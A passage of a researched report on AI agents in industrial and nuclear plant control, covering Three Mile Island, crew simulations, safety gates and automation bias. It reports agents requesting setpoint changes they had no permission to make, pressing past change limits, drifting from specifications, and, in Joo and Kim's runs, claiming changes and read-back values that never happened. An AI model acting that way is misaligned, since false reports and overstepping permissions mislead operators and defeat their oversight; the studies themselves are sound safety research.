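| NuHF-Claw | Help with navigation at low risk; otherwise suggest actions for approval | HTR-PM600 full-scope simulator, with three or six students | Task times and workload; no record of gate decisions |
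| Korean agent, Han and colleagues | Carry out a plan after approval | Integral pressurised-water reactor simulator | 20 successes in 20 runs of two simple scenarios |
| Korean agent, Kim and colleagues | Carry out an approved plan if each step passes two checks | Three constructed scenarios | Expected response in each; no success rates |
| PRO-AID, Dave and colleagues | Explain a diagnosis | Real liquid-sodium loop | Correct diagnosis of one false sensor reading |

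## What would each approach have seen at Three Mile Island?

Developers have mostly tested their agents on simulated events. The accident at Three Mile Island is a harder case because the instruments misled a real crew, and investigators then spent months finding out why. On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Pennsylvania plant lost cooling water through a stuck-open relief valve. The crew took more than two hours to stop the leak, and much of the core melted.

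### What the instruments showed

At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding the plant's steam generators stopped while staff were trying to clear a blocked filter. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so no water got through. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose until the relief valve opened. The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stayed open. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

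The relief valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controlled the pressure in the cooling system. The reactor vessel had no water gauge, so operators used the pressuriser level to judge how full the whole system was. With the valve open, water surged up into the pressuriser. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the tank. The pressuriser therefore looked full while the reactor was emptying.

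Suppose an always-on agent had been running that morning. At each moment it has only the readings so far, the written procedures and the plant's configuration records, which wrongly list the emergency feedwater valves as open. Most of the times below come from *Benchmarking an AI-Guided Reasoning-Based Operator Support System on the Three Mile Island* (Hanna, Son and Dinh, 2020). The sump and drain-tank times come from the October 1979 report of the presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny.

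| Time from start | What happened | Useful signals | Misleading signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Main feedwater stops; emergency pumps start against closed valves | Low water in the steam generators | Emergency pumps running; valves recorded as open |
| 7–11 seconds | Relief valve opens, reactor trips, valve sticks | Pressure keeps falling | Valve light goes out |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically | Pressure low while pressuriser level rises | The rising level, which suggests too much water |
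| 4 min 39 s | Operators throttle the injection | Less water going in at low pressure; coolant nearing its boiling point | Pressuriser level still high |
| 8 minutes | Operators open the feedwater valves | Pressure stays low after the repair | A real fault, now fixed, that could seem to explain everything |
| 11–15 minutes | Water collects in the containment sump; the relief valve's drain tank bursts its safety disc | Sump alarm; sudden loss of drain-tank pressure | More than 100 other alarms in the first few minutes |
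| 73 and 101 minutes | Operators stop the main coolant pumps in two stages | Temperature and pressure show boiling | Shaking pumps, which suggest a pump fault |
| 142 minutes | Operators close a backup valve and stop the leak | Pressure recovers | |

After an ordinary reactor trip, the coolant cools and shrinks, so the pressure and the pressuriser level both drop. Falling pressure alone would therefore not have revealed the leak at Three Mile Island. But after about a minute the level began to rise while the pressure kept falling. That combination, with the drain tank still filling, indicated an opening at the top of the pressuriser.

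The agent could also have checked for boiling. Water at 300 °C boils once the pressure falls below about 86 bar, and the plant normally ran at about 150 bar. The crew had both the temperature and pressure readings but, according to Hanna and colleagues, did not notice that the coolant had reached its boiling point.

The temperature of the pipe below the relief valve was a more ambiguous clue. One emergency procedure gave 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign that the valve was open. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, and the shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that readings of about 198 °F were familiar. An agent that had learned what was normal from the previous few weeks would have accepted 198 °F, though the 285 °F reached during the accident should still have stood out. A valve that opened briefly and closed properly would also have heated the pipe, so the agent would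 have had to notice that the pipe wasn't cooling down.

### A diagnosis in sixteen seconds

Hanna and colleagues ran something close to this experiment by feeding measurements from the accident, second by second, into a program that applies logical rules written by engineers. Under one rule, the relief valve is stuck if it has opened and the pressure keeps falling past the point at which the valve should have closed. The program identified the valve as stuck 16 seconds into the accident. It also treated the signal to close the valve as an attempt that might have failed. The crew could not tell from the light on the control panel whether the attempt had succeeded.

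A few simple rules and the right readings were enough to find the fault, but the researchers already knew which readings mattered, so the result doesn't show that an agent would have found it that morning. They chose 16 variables relevant to this accident and left out the pressuriser level, the reading that did most to mislead the crew. The test also covered only the accident. Pressure falls after ordinary trips too, so the 16-second rule might report a stuck valve when the valve has closed properly. Engineers would need to test the rule on many ordinary trips to find out how often this happens.

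*REACTOR* (Nelson, 1982) describes an earlier expert system meant to help crews diagnose accidents. The system in *A Simulation-Based Expert System for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics* (Hassberger and Lee, 1989) used rules to propose faults, simulated each one and compared the results with the plant's data. Hassberger and Lee applied it to data from Three Mile Island. Simulation is a useful check on a misleading valve light, because a model with the valve closed should not reproduce the falling pressure and rising water level.

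However, this check depends on the simulator being accurate. The Kemeny Commission found that the simulator used to train the crew could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. A neural network trained on that simulator in 1978 would have had no examples of the pattern it needed to recognise. Avoiding hindsight therefore means limiting both the agent's training data and its live readings to what was available at the time. Under that limit, a learned agent might have done no better than the crew.

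### What only the inquiries found

The telemetry shows that the operators throttled the injection but not why. The Kemeny Commission found that instructors had taught them never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure, so they cut the flow of water when the level climbed. The procedures did little to help them recognise that a leak could produce a high level.

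The control room made the mistake harder to correct. The drain-tank gauges were on the back of a tall panel, out of the operators' sight, and a maintenance tag covered one of the lights that would have shown the closed feedwater valves. The commission also found that several pieces of equipment involved in the accident, including the filter system where the trouble started, had a history of faults that the owner had not properly fixed. An agent with access to the maintenance records might have found these repeated faults, but it couldn't have seen the tag covering the light.

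The most important discovery was that much the same thing had happened before. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressure fell from about 155 to 60 bar in 21 minutes, according to an NRC summary. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, an entry in its catalogue of accident precursors, records that the coolant reached its boiling point within six minutes and the pressuriser level rose to its maximum. About 25 minutes later, the operator realised the relief valve was open and closed the backup valve.

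Davis-Besse was running at only about 9% of full power, so its core gave off far less heat and the plant escaped serious harm. Its crew had also cut back the injection because of the high level. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor there, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

In testimony held by the NRC, an engineer in a reactor design group at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, recalled hearing about the event the same day. Engineers at the company later wrote memos urging clearer instructions on when operators could safely stop the injection. The Kemeny Commission found that the company and the NRC had both investigated the event, but neither had sent that warning to other plants before March 1979. The crew at Three Mile Island therefore had to work out for themselves what others in the industry already knew.

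### What earlier advice could have changed

The operators throttled the injection 157 seconds after it began. If an agent had started a calculation at the beginning of the injection and taken 150 seconds, the upper limit reported for NuHF-Claw's language-model step, its advice would have arrived seven seconds before the operators acted, too late for anyone to read and discuss it.

There was much more time to close the backup valve. The last main coolant pumps ran until 101 minutes into the accident, and the serious core damage came after that. An agent that took 20 minutes to identify the leak could still have prevented most of the harm if the crew had believed it. But its advice would have contradicted their training and what two instruments appeared to show. A safety gate that required their approval would have left the decision to people who thought the system had too much water. One operator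 testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the valve, so the correction may have come from someone who had not spent two hours believing the wrong explanation.

The inquiries into Three Mile Island helped other plants with the same valves and training, which a live agent at Three Mile Island could not have done. The NRC later required a reliable indication of whether relief valves were open and a display of how close the coolant was to boiling. These signals helped crews at other plants, and any agent installed later would have them as inputs.

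A good post-event analysis of Davis-Besse could also have improved a live monitor. Its records contained a real example of pressure falling while the pressuriser filled, labelled with the right cause. Engineers could have used it to correct the simulator and to train or test an agent. A continuous monitor could, in turn, have preserved evidence for the Three Mile Island inquiry. The plant's alarm printer fell more than two hours behind events and jammed at one point, losing some of the record. A log of which screens the operators consulted would also have helped.

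### Simulating the crew with language models

An inquiry can't rerun an accident to see whether a different crew would have made the same mistake. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this with language models, simulating one control-room team at Three Mile Island and another at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a test in 1986.

The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 plays three members of each team. Each role has a prompt describing the person's knowledge, duties, rank and likely behaviour under stress. At the start of each round, the program announces what has happened at the plant, following the historical timeline. The three characters then speak in order of rank, after reading everything said so far. A Three Mile Island run has 15 rounds of about ten minutes each, and a Chernobyl run has 12 rounds of about two minutes. Afterwards, a separate "report agent" reads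 the transcript and scores the team on five measures:

| Measure | What it records | Three Mile Island, 23 runs | Chernobyl, 19 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision delay | Time until someone identifies the right diagnosis or recovery action | 130–140 minutes | No recovery in any run |
| Incorrect procedure rate | Share of procedural decisions or statements that are wrong | 0–100%, mean 37% | 0–100%, mean 36% |
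| Communication suppression | How far people withhold concerns or ignore those of others | 100% in every run | 100% in every run |
| Authority pressure cascade | Whether pressure from the top reaches the lowest rank | 11 runs | 19 runs |
| Frame lock | How firmly the team holds to a wrong explanation, from 0 to 10 | Mean 4.4 | Mean 0.2 |

A run passed if it met every criterion that Xiao and colleagues had drawn from the history of the accident it simulated. Ten of the 23 scored runs passed for Three Mile Island (43.5%), and ten of 19 passed for Chernobyl (52.6%). Another eight runs were excluded because the report agent failed to produce usable scores. Every run that failed missed only the criterion for the incorrect procedure rate. The researchers attribute these failures to inconsistent scoring and regard the pass rates as a lower limit on how faithful the simulation is.

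The decision delay in the passing runs averaged 134.8 minutes, close to the researchers' historical figure of 138, but a hidden moderator, also a language model, enforced much of this agreement. When a character found the right answer too early or challenged a superior too strongly, the moderator privately told that character to behave more like the historical person in the next round. In pilot runs without the moderator, the characters tended to diagnose the problem substantially sooner than the real crew did. The average delay in the main runs is therefore weak evidence of how long a team of language models would take if left alone.

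The perfect score for communication suppression has a similar explanation: the prompts specified each character's rank and deference, and the moderator corrected characters who departed from their roles. The simulation also seems to have the chain of command wrong. It gives George Kunder the lowest rank in the Three Mile Island crew, but the Kemeny Commission identifies him as the superintendent of technical support, who arrived about 45 minutes after the accident began. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how authority affected that crew.

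TEAM-SimHRA may still be useful for generating possible conversations for an analyst to examine. The researchers eventually hope to use its scores as probabilities in a risk model, which would require evidence that the scores change when a crew performs well.

### Testing a model on a famous accident

In the pilot runs, the model may have reached its early diagnoses by reasoning from the plant data better than the crew did, or by recognising the accident. Three Mile Island is one of the most widely discussed industrial accidents, and the simulation uses the real operators' names. Xiao and colleagues report no test that would distinguish reasoning from recall.

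Knowing about the accident helps a working agent, just as it helps an operator, but a high score on Three Mile Island doesn't show how the agent would handle an accident nobody has written about. The problem is milder for rule-based software, which isn't trained on the inquiry reports but is written by programmers who have read them.

Removing the names and dates would help, but a model could still recognise the sequence of events. A better test would be to simulate a night that begins the same way, except that the relief valve closes properly and the pressuriser fills because the injection is adding too much water. A model that still reports a stuck valve is probably repeating what it learned about the accident. Engineers could also check when the model first reports the stuck valve. If it does so at ten seconds, before the valve was due to close, it can't have inferred the fault from the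 readings.

Davis-Besse would be a good comparison for testing simulated crews, because the fault was nearly the same as at Three Mile Island but the crew found it in less than half an hour. TEAM-SimHRA's results would be much more convincing if it could reproduce both crews' delays with the moderator switched off and the plants disguised. A live agent needs to be tested on new accident scenarios, written after its training ended and run on a simulator that can reproduce a rising pressuriser level during a leak.

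## What happens when an AI agent may change a plant's settings?

The agents described so far mostly gave advice or acted on simulators. In 2026, two researchers in South Korea let language-model agents change settings on a real air-handling plant. The agents usually reached their modest targets, but they also requested many changes they had no permission to make, and in several runs they reported changes that had never happened. Simulated chemical plants offer better evidence on what different kinds of safety gate can stop and what happens when a gate blocks the wrong thing.

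### Fourteen runs on a real plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) used a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies a chamber with very dry air, as industrial dry rooms require. The plant consists of commercial equipment, and several research groups use it daily. In each run, the agent could change one setpoint, a target value for the plant's ordinary controllers. On the ladder of interventions from the first section, this is changing a setting within limits. Every ten minutes, a program prompted the agent to continue.

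In eight runs, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly less dry, raising its dew point to between −24 and −21 °C by adjusting the humidity setpoint within a range of 3% to 7%. All eight succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. In the other six, the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.3 to 0.9 °C by changing the temperature of the supply air. Four succeeded, in about an hour. The two that failed began after other experiments had left the chamber unusually warm, so the target temperature band may have been out of reach.

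The agents may not deserve all the credit for the four successes. According to Joo and Kim, the chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply air, with a time constant of about three hours. The plant's rules for automated changes allowed a total change of 3 °C. That would eventually warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C, but in the first hour by only:

0.5 × (1 − e^(−1/3)) ≈ 0.14 °C

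The chamber had to warm by only 0.3 °C to enter the band, so it may already have been warming up. Joo and Kim describe no comparison runs in which the setpoint stayed the same.

### What the safety layer refused

Every command went through a safety gate, which Joo and Kim call a safety layer. The checks ran in this order:

1. The setting must be on the list for that run.
2. The value must be within the permitted range.
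3. Nobody may have changed the plant's settings recently.
4. The change must meet the plant's existing rules for automated changes. These cover absolute limits, the size of a single step, the total change per hour and overall, and the waiting time between changes.

If a command passed, the layer wrote the new value to the controller and read it back. It logged every command, accepted or refused. The NuHF-Claw paper reports no decisions by its gate, so this log is much better evidence of how a gate behaves.

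The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setting that the run did not allow: the chilled-water setpoint eleven times, the desiccant rotor (a wheel that dries the air) three times and the fan once. Nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Two more commands failed before reaching the layer because they named a setpoint that the plant does not open to outside control.

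The 41% refusal rate is less alarming than it sounds because Joo and Kim told the agents only the goal and left them to discover their permissions from the refusals. The plant's guidance also recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, so those eleven requests may have been sensible engineering, even though the test forbade them. The nine requests beyond the total-change limit are harder to justify. In one run, the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached the limit, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

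Setpoints changed only through the layer during the runs, and every run ended with the original value restored. The third check is still untested because nobody else touched the controls during any run.

### Changes that never happened

Joo and Kim had two language models check the agents' factual claims against the readings and tool outputs available at each turn. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, 24% to 68% of the claims in a run were unsupported. With gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, 4% to 19% were. The results are not fully comparable because gpt-5.6-sol attempted only the dew-point task. It was also one of the two judges, although the other judge's results followed the same pattern from run to run.

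An unsupported claim can still be true. A correct reading repeated from ten minutes earlier, for example, might count as unsupported. But in at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, GLM-5.2 sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes. For four of them, it also gave a value it claimed to have read back from the controller. Twice it detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

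A safety gate cannot catch these false reports, because the agent proposes nothing for the gate to check. An operator who trusted them might have gone looking for a faulty valve, and a post-event analyst would have added five events to the timeline that never happened. Joo and Kim therefore want the record to come from the safety layer's log, not the agent's account.

Better prompting may reduce unsupported claims. In two runs, the program put the current readings into each prompt and prompted the agent again whenever it answered without using a tool. In these runs, 31% to 38% of claims were unsupported, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without these additions. The two runs were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

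### Lessons left in the journal

The agents also made little use of the plant's history. In a separate test, Joo and Kim replayed four incidents from the plant's records and asked four language models to diagnose them. The models could search the operating journal, which contained the records of those incidents, but they did so in only 4 of 80 attempts, and two models never did.

Joo and Kim then supplied the relevant lesson in three ways. They wrote it into a plant description in the prompt, put the original journal entry in the prompt, or left the entry in the searchable journal. The scores below are the average share of available points earned, and bonus points can raise a score above 1.

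| Incident | Lesson in the plant description | Journal entry in the prompt | Entry only in the journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drying unit oscillates | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Equipment stops after low airflow | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Drying unit repeatedly stops itself | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Someone changes setpoints from outside the agent's server | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The low-airflow incident began with a humidity reading stuck at 0%. The models earned full marks for identifying this trigger when the lesson was in the plant description, but a third of the marks when it was only in the journal.

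This is a problem for anyone who hopes that post-event analysis will improve a live agent. Engineers had written down the warning from Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident, but it never reached the crew. An agent with a searchable archive could miss a recorded warning in much the same way. Someone has to choose which lessons go into the prompt, or make the search run every time, whether or not the model calls it. Choosing was easy in this test because Joo and Kim knew which incident each question was about. The plant's journal and documents total about 1.5 million characters, while the description in the prompt has about 45,000.

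### A gate that looks 30 minutes ahead

Joo and Kim's safety layer compares each command with fixed limits. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a gate that predicts what a command would do. The test used a standard simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids. The top product was supposed to be 99% the lighter liquid, and the bottom product only 1%.

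Rosenthal compared four controllers:

- Ordinary feedback controllers with fixed purity targets.
- A model predictive controller, which uses a simplified linear model of the column to plan its moves.
- An agent, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that chose new purity targets every five minutes for the model predictive controller to pursue.
- The same agent with the gate.

For each proposal, the gate copies the column's current state into a second simulation. It runs that simulation 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, assuming the feed doesn't change. It then checks nine constraints on product purity, liquid levels, flows and the range of the controls. If the simulated column breaks any of them, the gate blocks the proposal, substitutes the last target it accepted, and logs which constraint failed and by how much.

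Without the gate, the agent had a lower 95th-percentile error than the model predictive controller, 59 against 162, when the column started away from its normal operating point and had to reach its targets. Rosenthal measured error by adding up the deviation from the specification over time. But about 416 of the agent's 800 attempts at this task failed, and the error figures appear to cover only the attempts that finished. The model predictive controller also uses a linear model, which is least reliable away from the normal operating point. A conventional controller with a nonlinear model might have done better, but Rosenthal did not test one.

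The agent did much worse when the column was already on target and the feed changed. Its 95th-percentile error was 3.9, about ten times the conventional controller's 0.38. With a second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, the error was 1.7 to 2 times the conventional controller's. The conventional controller's lead therefore depends heavily on which language model the agent uses.

One cause was an ambiguous instruction to minimise error, which did not specify that the error was relative to the original specification. At one operating point, after the feed flow rose by 20%, the agent abandoned that specification in six of ten runs and moved its targets towards whatever the disturbed column was producing. When Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the problem disappeared in all ten runs and the worst error fell from 11.5 to 0.13, compared with 0.77 using the old prompt and the gate.

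The gate accepted the first steps of this drift because each looked harmless over the next 30 minutes if the agent changed nothing else. By the time a forecast broke a constraint, the last accepted target had already drifted, so substituting that target kept the column off specification. None of the runs Rosenthal checked recovered within the hour.

### A target on the edge of a limit

In the main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 cases, it replaced a target that had deviated from the specification, which Rosenthal counts as correcting a harmful proposal. In 221 cases, it changed nothing, because it blocked the specification and then restored it. The other 51 blocks ended the run, because the gate had no earlier accepted target to use instead.

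Most of the blocks, 534 of 590, had a single cause. The specification called for 99% purity at the top of the column, and the gate's upper limit was also 99%. After a feed change, the conventional controller tended to settle up to 0.06 percentage points above its target, which was enough to break the limit. Since 318 of the blocked proposals were harmful and 318 + 534 is 262 more than 590, at least 262 blocks must belong to both groups. In those cases, the gate stopped a harmful proposal only because its upper limit was the same as the purity target.

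The gate sometimes produced absurd results. At one operating point where the agent had behaved well, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, even though that proposal was simply the specification. At the normal operating point, it blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run of three scenarios, so the agent had no influence after its first decision. The column performed at least as well as it had with the ungated agent.

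Rosenthal suggests moving the target slightly inside the limit. A margin of 0.1 percentage points would cover the overshoots in this test, though Rosenthal has not yet tried it.

### Recovering from faults

Fault recovery gives an agent more ways to go wrong, because it may have to start a spare pump, reroute a flow or cut production. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a fault-recovery agent on two simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor. Monitoring software identified the fault for the agent, which then proposed a response and tried it on a simulated copy of the plant. If the response failed there, the agent received the reason and tried again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

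With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent recovered from all 50 faults in the mixing tanks and 28 of 30 in the reactor. With GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, it recovered from 41 faults in the tanks and 23 in the reactor. Average times ranged from 33 to 52 seconds.

Feedback corrected many mistakes, but some persisted. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini failed in six of ten runs, and none of the runs that needed a second attempt succeeded. When the main pump in the mixing plant was degraded, the same model included every pump and valve it needed but often switched on the degraded pump as well. The scores also don't measure diagnosis. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated copy can test responses only to faults that engineers have already modelled.

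In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) gave the agents imperfect diagnoses. They simulated a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. The agents could start spare pumps and change setpoints but could not override the plant's 11 automatic protective functions. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows how often it stopped with an agent running under different checks on its actions. The agent could act every five minutes while a fault lasted in the first column of results, but only on new events in the other columns.

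| Check on each action | GPT-5 nano, every five minutes | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid commands and ranges only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules plus simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

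Every arrangement did better than leaving the plant alone. The study did not compare them with human operators, who would probably also have done better than no action, since several of the faults needed only a spare pump. Each model and check had only one run per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be chance.

The largest difference was for Llama, the smallest model, which had 13 stops without further checks and 7 with the rules. The rules also required the model to fill in a structured record of its evidence and the procedure it was following, and with that requirement it started spare pumps in four scenarios where it had previously done nothing. This may explain more of the difference than the blocking of bad actions does. Review by the same language model was a poor safeguard, and in two of the five columns there were two more stops with it than without it.

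Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agents were deciding, so their results don't show how slow checks would affect a running plant. With GPT-5 nano acting on new events, the average decision took 28 seconds with the rules and 118 seconds with the simulation. With Mistral running on a local computer, it took 405 seconds with the simulation. In one scenario, a failed pump stops the plant after 414 seconds (6.9 minutes). Without the pause, the Mistral agent would have had nine seconds to notice the fault.

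### Fixed limits or forward simulation

The two kinds of gate depend on different things and miss different mistakes:

| | Fixed limits and rules | Forward simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Forbidden settings, values out of range, changes that are too large or too frequent, missing evidence or procedure steps | Permitted changes that would break a modelled limit during the forecast |
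| What it misses | Harmful changes within the limits | Harm after the forecast ends, slow drift through acceptable steps, faults missing from the model |
| What it depends on | Limits and rules that suit the current plant configuration | An accurate model, the correct current state, and well-placed limits |

One OperAItor scenario shows how a permitted change can do harm. A drum that collects liquid at the top of the distillation column was leaking, and an agent with only the basic checks lowered the drum's target level. The new value was within the permitted range, but it made the drum empty faster. The plant stopped 23 minutes into the scenario, compared with 46 when nobody intervened. With the simulation check, the agent reduced production instead and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

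A simulation can also show when a fixed limit no longer suits the plant's configuration. In the made-up plant, for example, the flow band is set for two pumps, so it doesn't suit the plant while pump A is out. The simulation can show this only if someone has recorded the outage.

The tests of simulation gates were easier than real use in one respect, because the "plant" and its copy ran on the same model. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI controller for a factory heating network that learned in a simulation. Over two days, the simulation matched the measured electricity and gas totals to within about 6%. On the real network, the controller ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. An error close to 6% in a model of Rosenthal's column would be much larger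 than the 0.06-point overshoots that triggered most of the blocks.

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out that rule checks take almost no time, so an agent can revise its proposal many times, whereas even a short simulation is slow. It therefore makes sense to check the rules first and simulate only the proposals that pass. More checking does not always give a better result, though. In OperAItor, using both rules and simulation had more stops than using rules alone with GPT-5 nano and Llama, possibly because the extra check also blocked useful actions.

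Engineers also have to decide what the plant does after an agent's change is blocked. Joo and Kim's layer left the setting unchanged, which is reasonable if the plant is stable but could be dangerous if a fault is getting worse. Rosenthal's gate returned to the last accepted target, which had sometimes drifted. The heating network had a more dependable fallback, because its ordinary rule-based controller took over whenever a storage tank's temperature left the permitted range.

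### Three months of chiller control

AI that does not use language has controlled real equipment for much longer than the agents in Joo and Kim's runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER, a controller that ran the cooling plants of a mixed-use commercial building and a university campus for about three months each. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a score for the results of its actions. The score for each five-minute step was better when the plant used less energy. BCOOLER worked from about fifty measurements of the equipment, weather and cooling demand.

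BCOOLER used 13% less energy than the existing Trane controllers at the commercial building and 9% less at the university, and it met the comfort requirements about as often. The comparison was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the Trane controllers when they refitted the plants.

The limits on BCOOLER resembled both kinds of gate. Some restricted the actions it could choose, so it could not break them. Others applied to future sensor readings, so BCOOLER could only predict whether an action would break them.

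The tests took place in spring or autumn weather, and the savings were larger when it was cooler and the equipment was running below capacity, so they would probably be smaller in a hot summer. A bad decision would mostly have meant an uncomfortable building or a wasted hour of electricity. Three months of good results are therefore little evidence of how an agent would perform on equipment where one wrong setting could cause an accident.

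## What does constant advice do to the operators?

Good advice makes operators faster, at least in simulators. Amazu and colleagues split the volunteers in their formaldehyde-plant experiment into four groups, each with more help than the last. The first had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had alarm prioritisation, which filtered out less critical alarms. The third read its procedures on screen. The fourth had everything the third had, plus an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps.

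Each row of the table compares a group with the one before it.

| What the researchers added | Two simpler faults | Overheating reactor with a flood of alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm prioritisation | Fewer alarms in one scenario | Fewer failures, but less accurate cooling settings |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one scenario | Fewer alarms acknowledged, with no clear change in outcome |
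| AI decision support | Faster reaction and recovery, and fewer alarms, in both | More alarms acknowledged, with no other clear change |

The AI system saved time on the simpler faults, and in one of them people also chose more accurate settings. It did not significantly reduce the number of people who failed in any scenario, but with 21 people in each of the two groups compared, the experiment may have been too small to detect a reduction. A drop from six failures to three, for example, could easily happen by chance.

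In the alarm flood, alarm prioritisation was the only addition that reduced failures, and it needs no language model. That result is shaky because Amazu and colleagues made nearly a hundred comparisons, of which about five would look significant by chance. The time savings from the AI system were far too clear to be due to chance. But an agent would be most valuable when a crew is overwhelmed, and this experiment found the least benefit from AI advice in that situation.

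### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the largest recent test, a hospital experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed vital signs and laboratory results for ten patients and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes pointing out the relevant data, or both.

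Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means people became more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger. The notes did little to prevent this, even when the data they pointed out contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said it overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had.

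Most of the participants were students, and a licensed operator with years at the same plant might resist bad advice better. But the experiment suggests that an explanation may not protect the operator from it. On the night shift in the made-up plant, an agent might report "leak, 94%" beside a trend that plainly shows pump B stopping, and the operator could still start the leak procedure with the right evidence on the screen.

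The formaldehyde experiment may show how this happens. In the simplest scenario, people with the AI system opened fewer procedures than people without it. That is efficient when the advice is right, because the system has already picked out the steps they need. If the advice had been wrong, they would have had less information in front of them to check it against.

### Losing practice

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, summarises her argument that as automatic systems become more capable, people are left to monitor them, step in and recover from failures, but get less routine practice at doing so. An operator who always receives a shortcut to pump B's screen has no reason to learn where the screen is. When the agent is out of service,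 that operator may take longer to find it than someone who never had an agent.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this pattern in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how strongly more automation was associated with better or worse results, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
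|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation therefore helped while it worked and hurt when it stopped, but results varied considerably between experiments. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Awareness fell in five, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

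The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, with a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. On the ladder of interventions, this is roughly the step from displaying "pump B stopped, pump A tagged out" to recommending "restart pump B". Only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured performance after a failure, so the result is not a strong argument for agents that inform without recommending.

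Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, so results from one may not apply to the other. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts. Participants had also used the automation only for the length of an experiment, whereas Bainbridge worried about skills that fade over months or years. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that people lose track of what a machine is doing than that they forget how to do the job.

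### Adding to the noise

An agent's messages add to alarms that may already be more than an operator can handle. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. After an upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes. Similarly, under the American standard ISA-18.2, an alarm flood starts at about ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator.

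On 24 July 1994, the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded after a process upset. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the number of alarms among the reasons the operators responded less effectively. The control-panel graphics also gave no overview of the process, and the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut.

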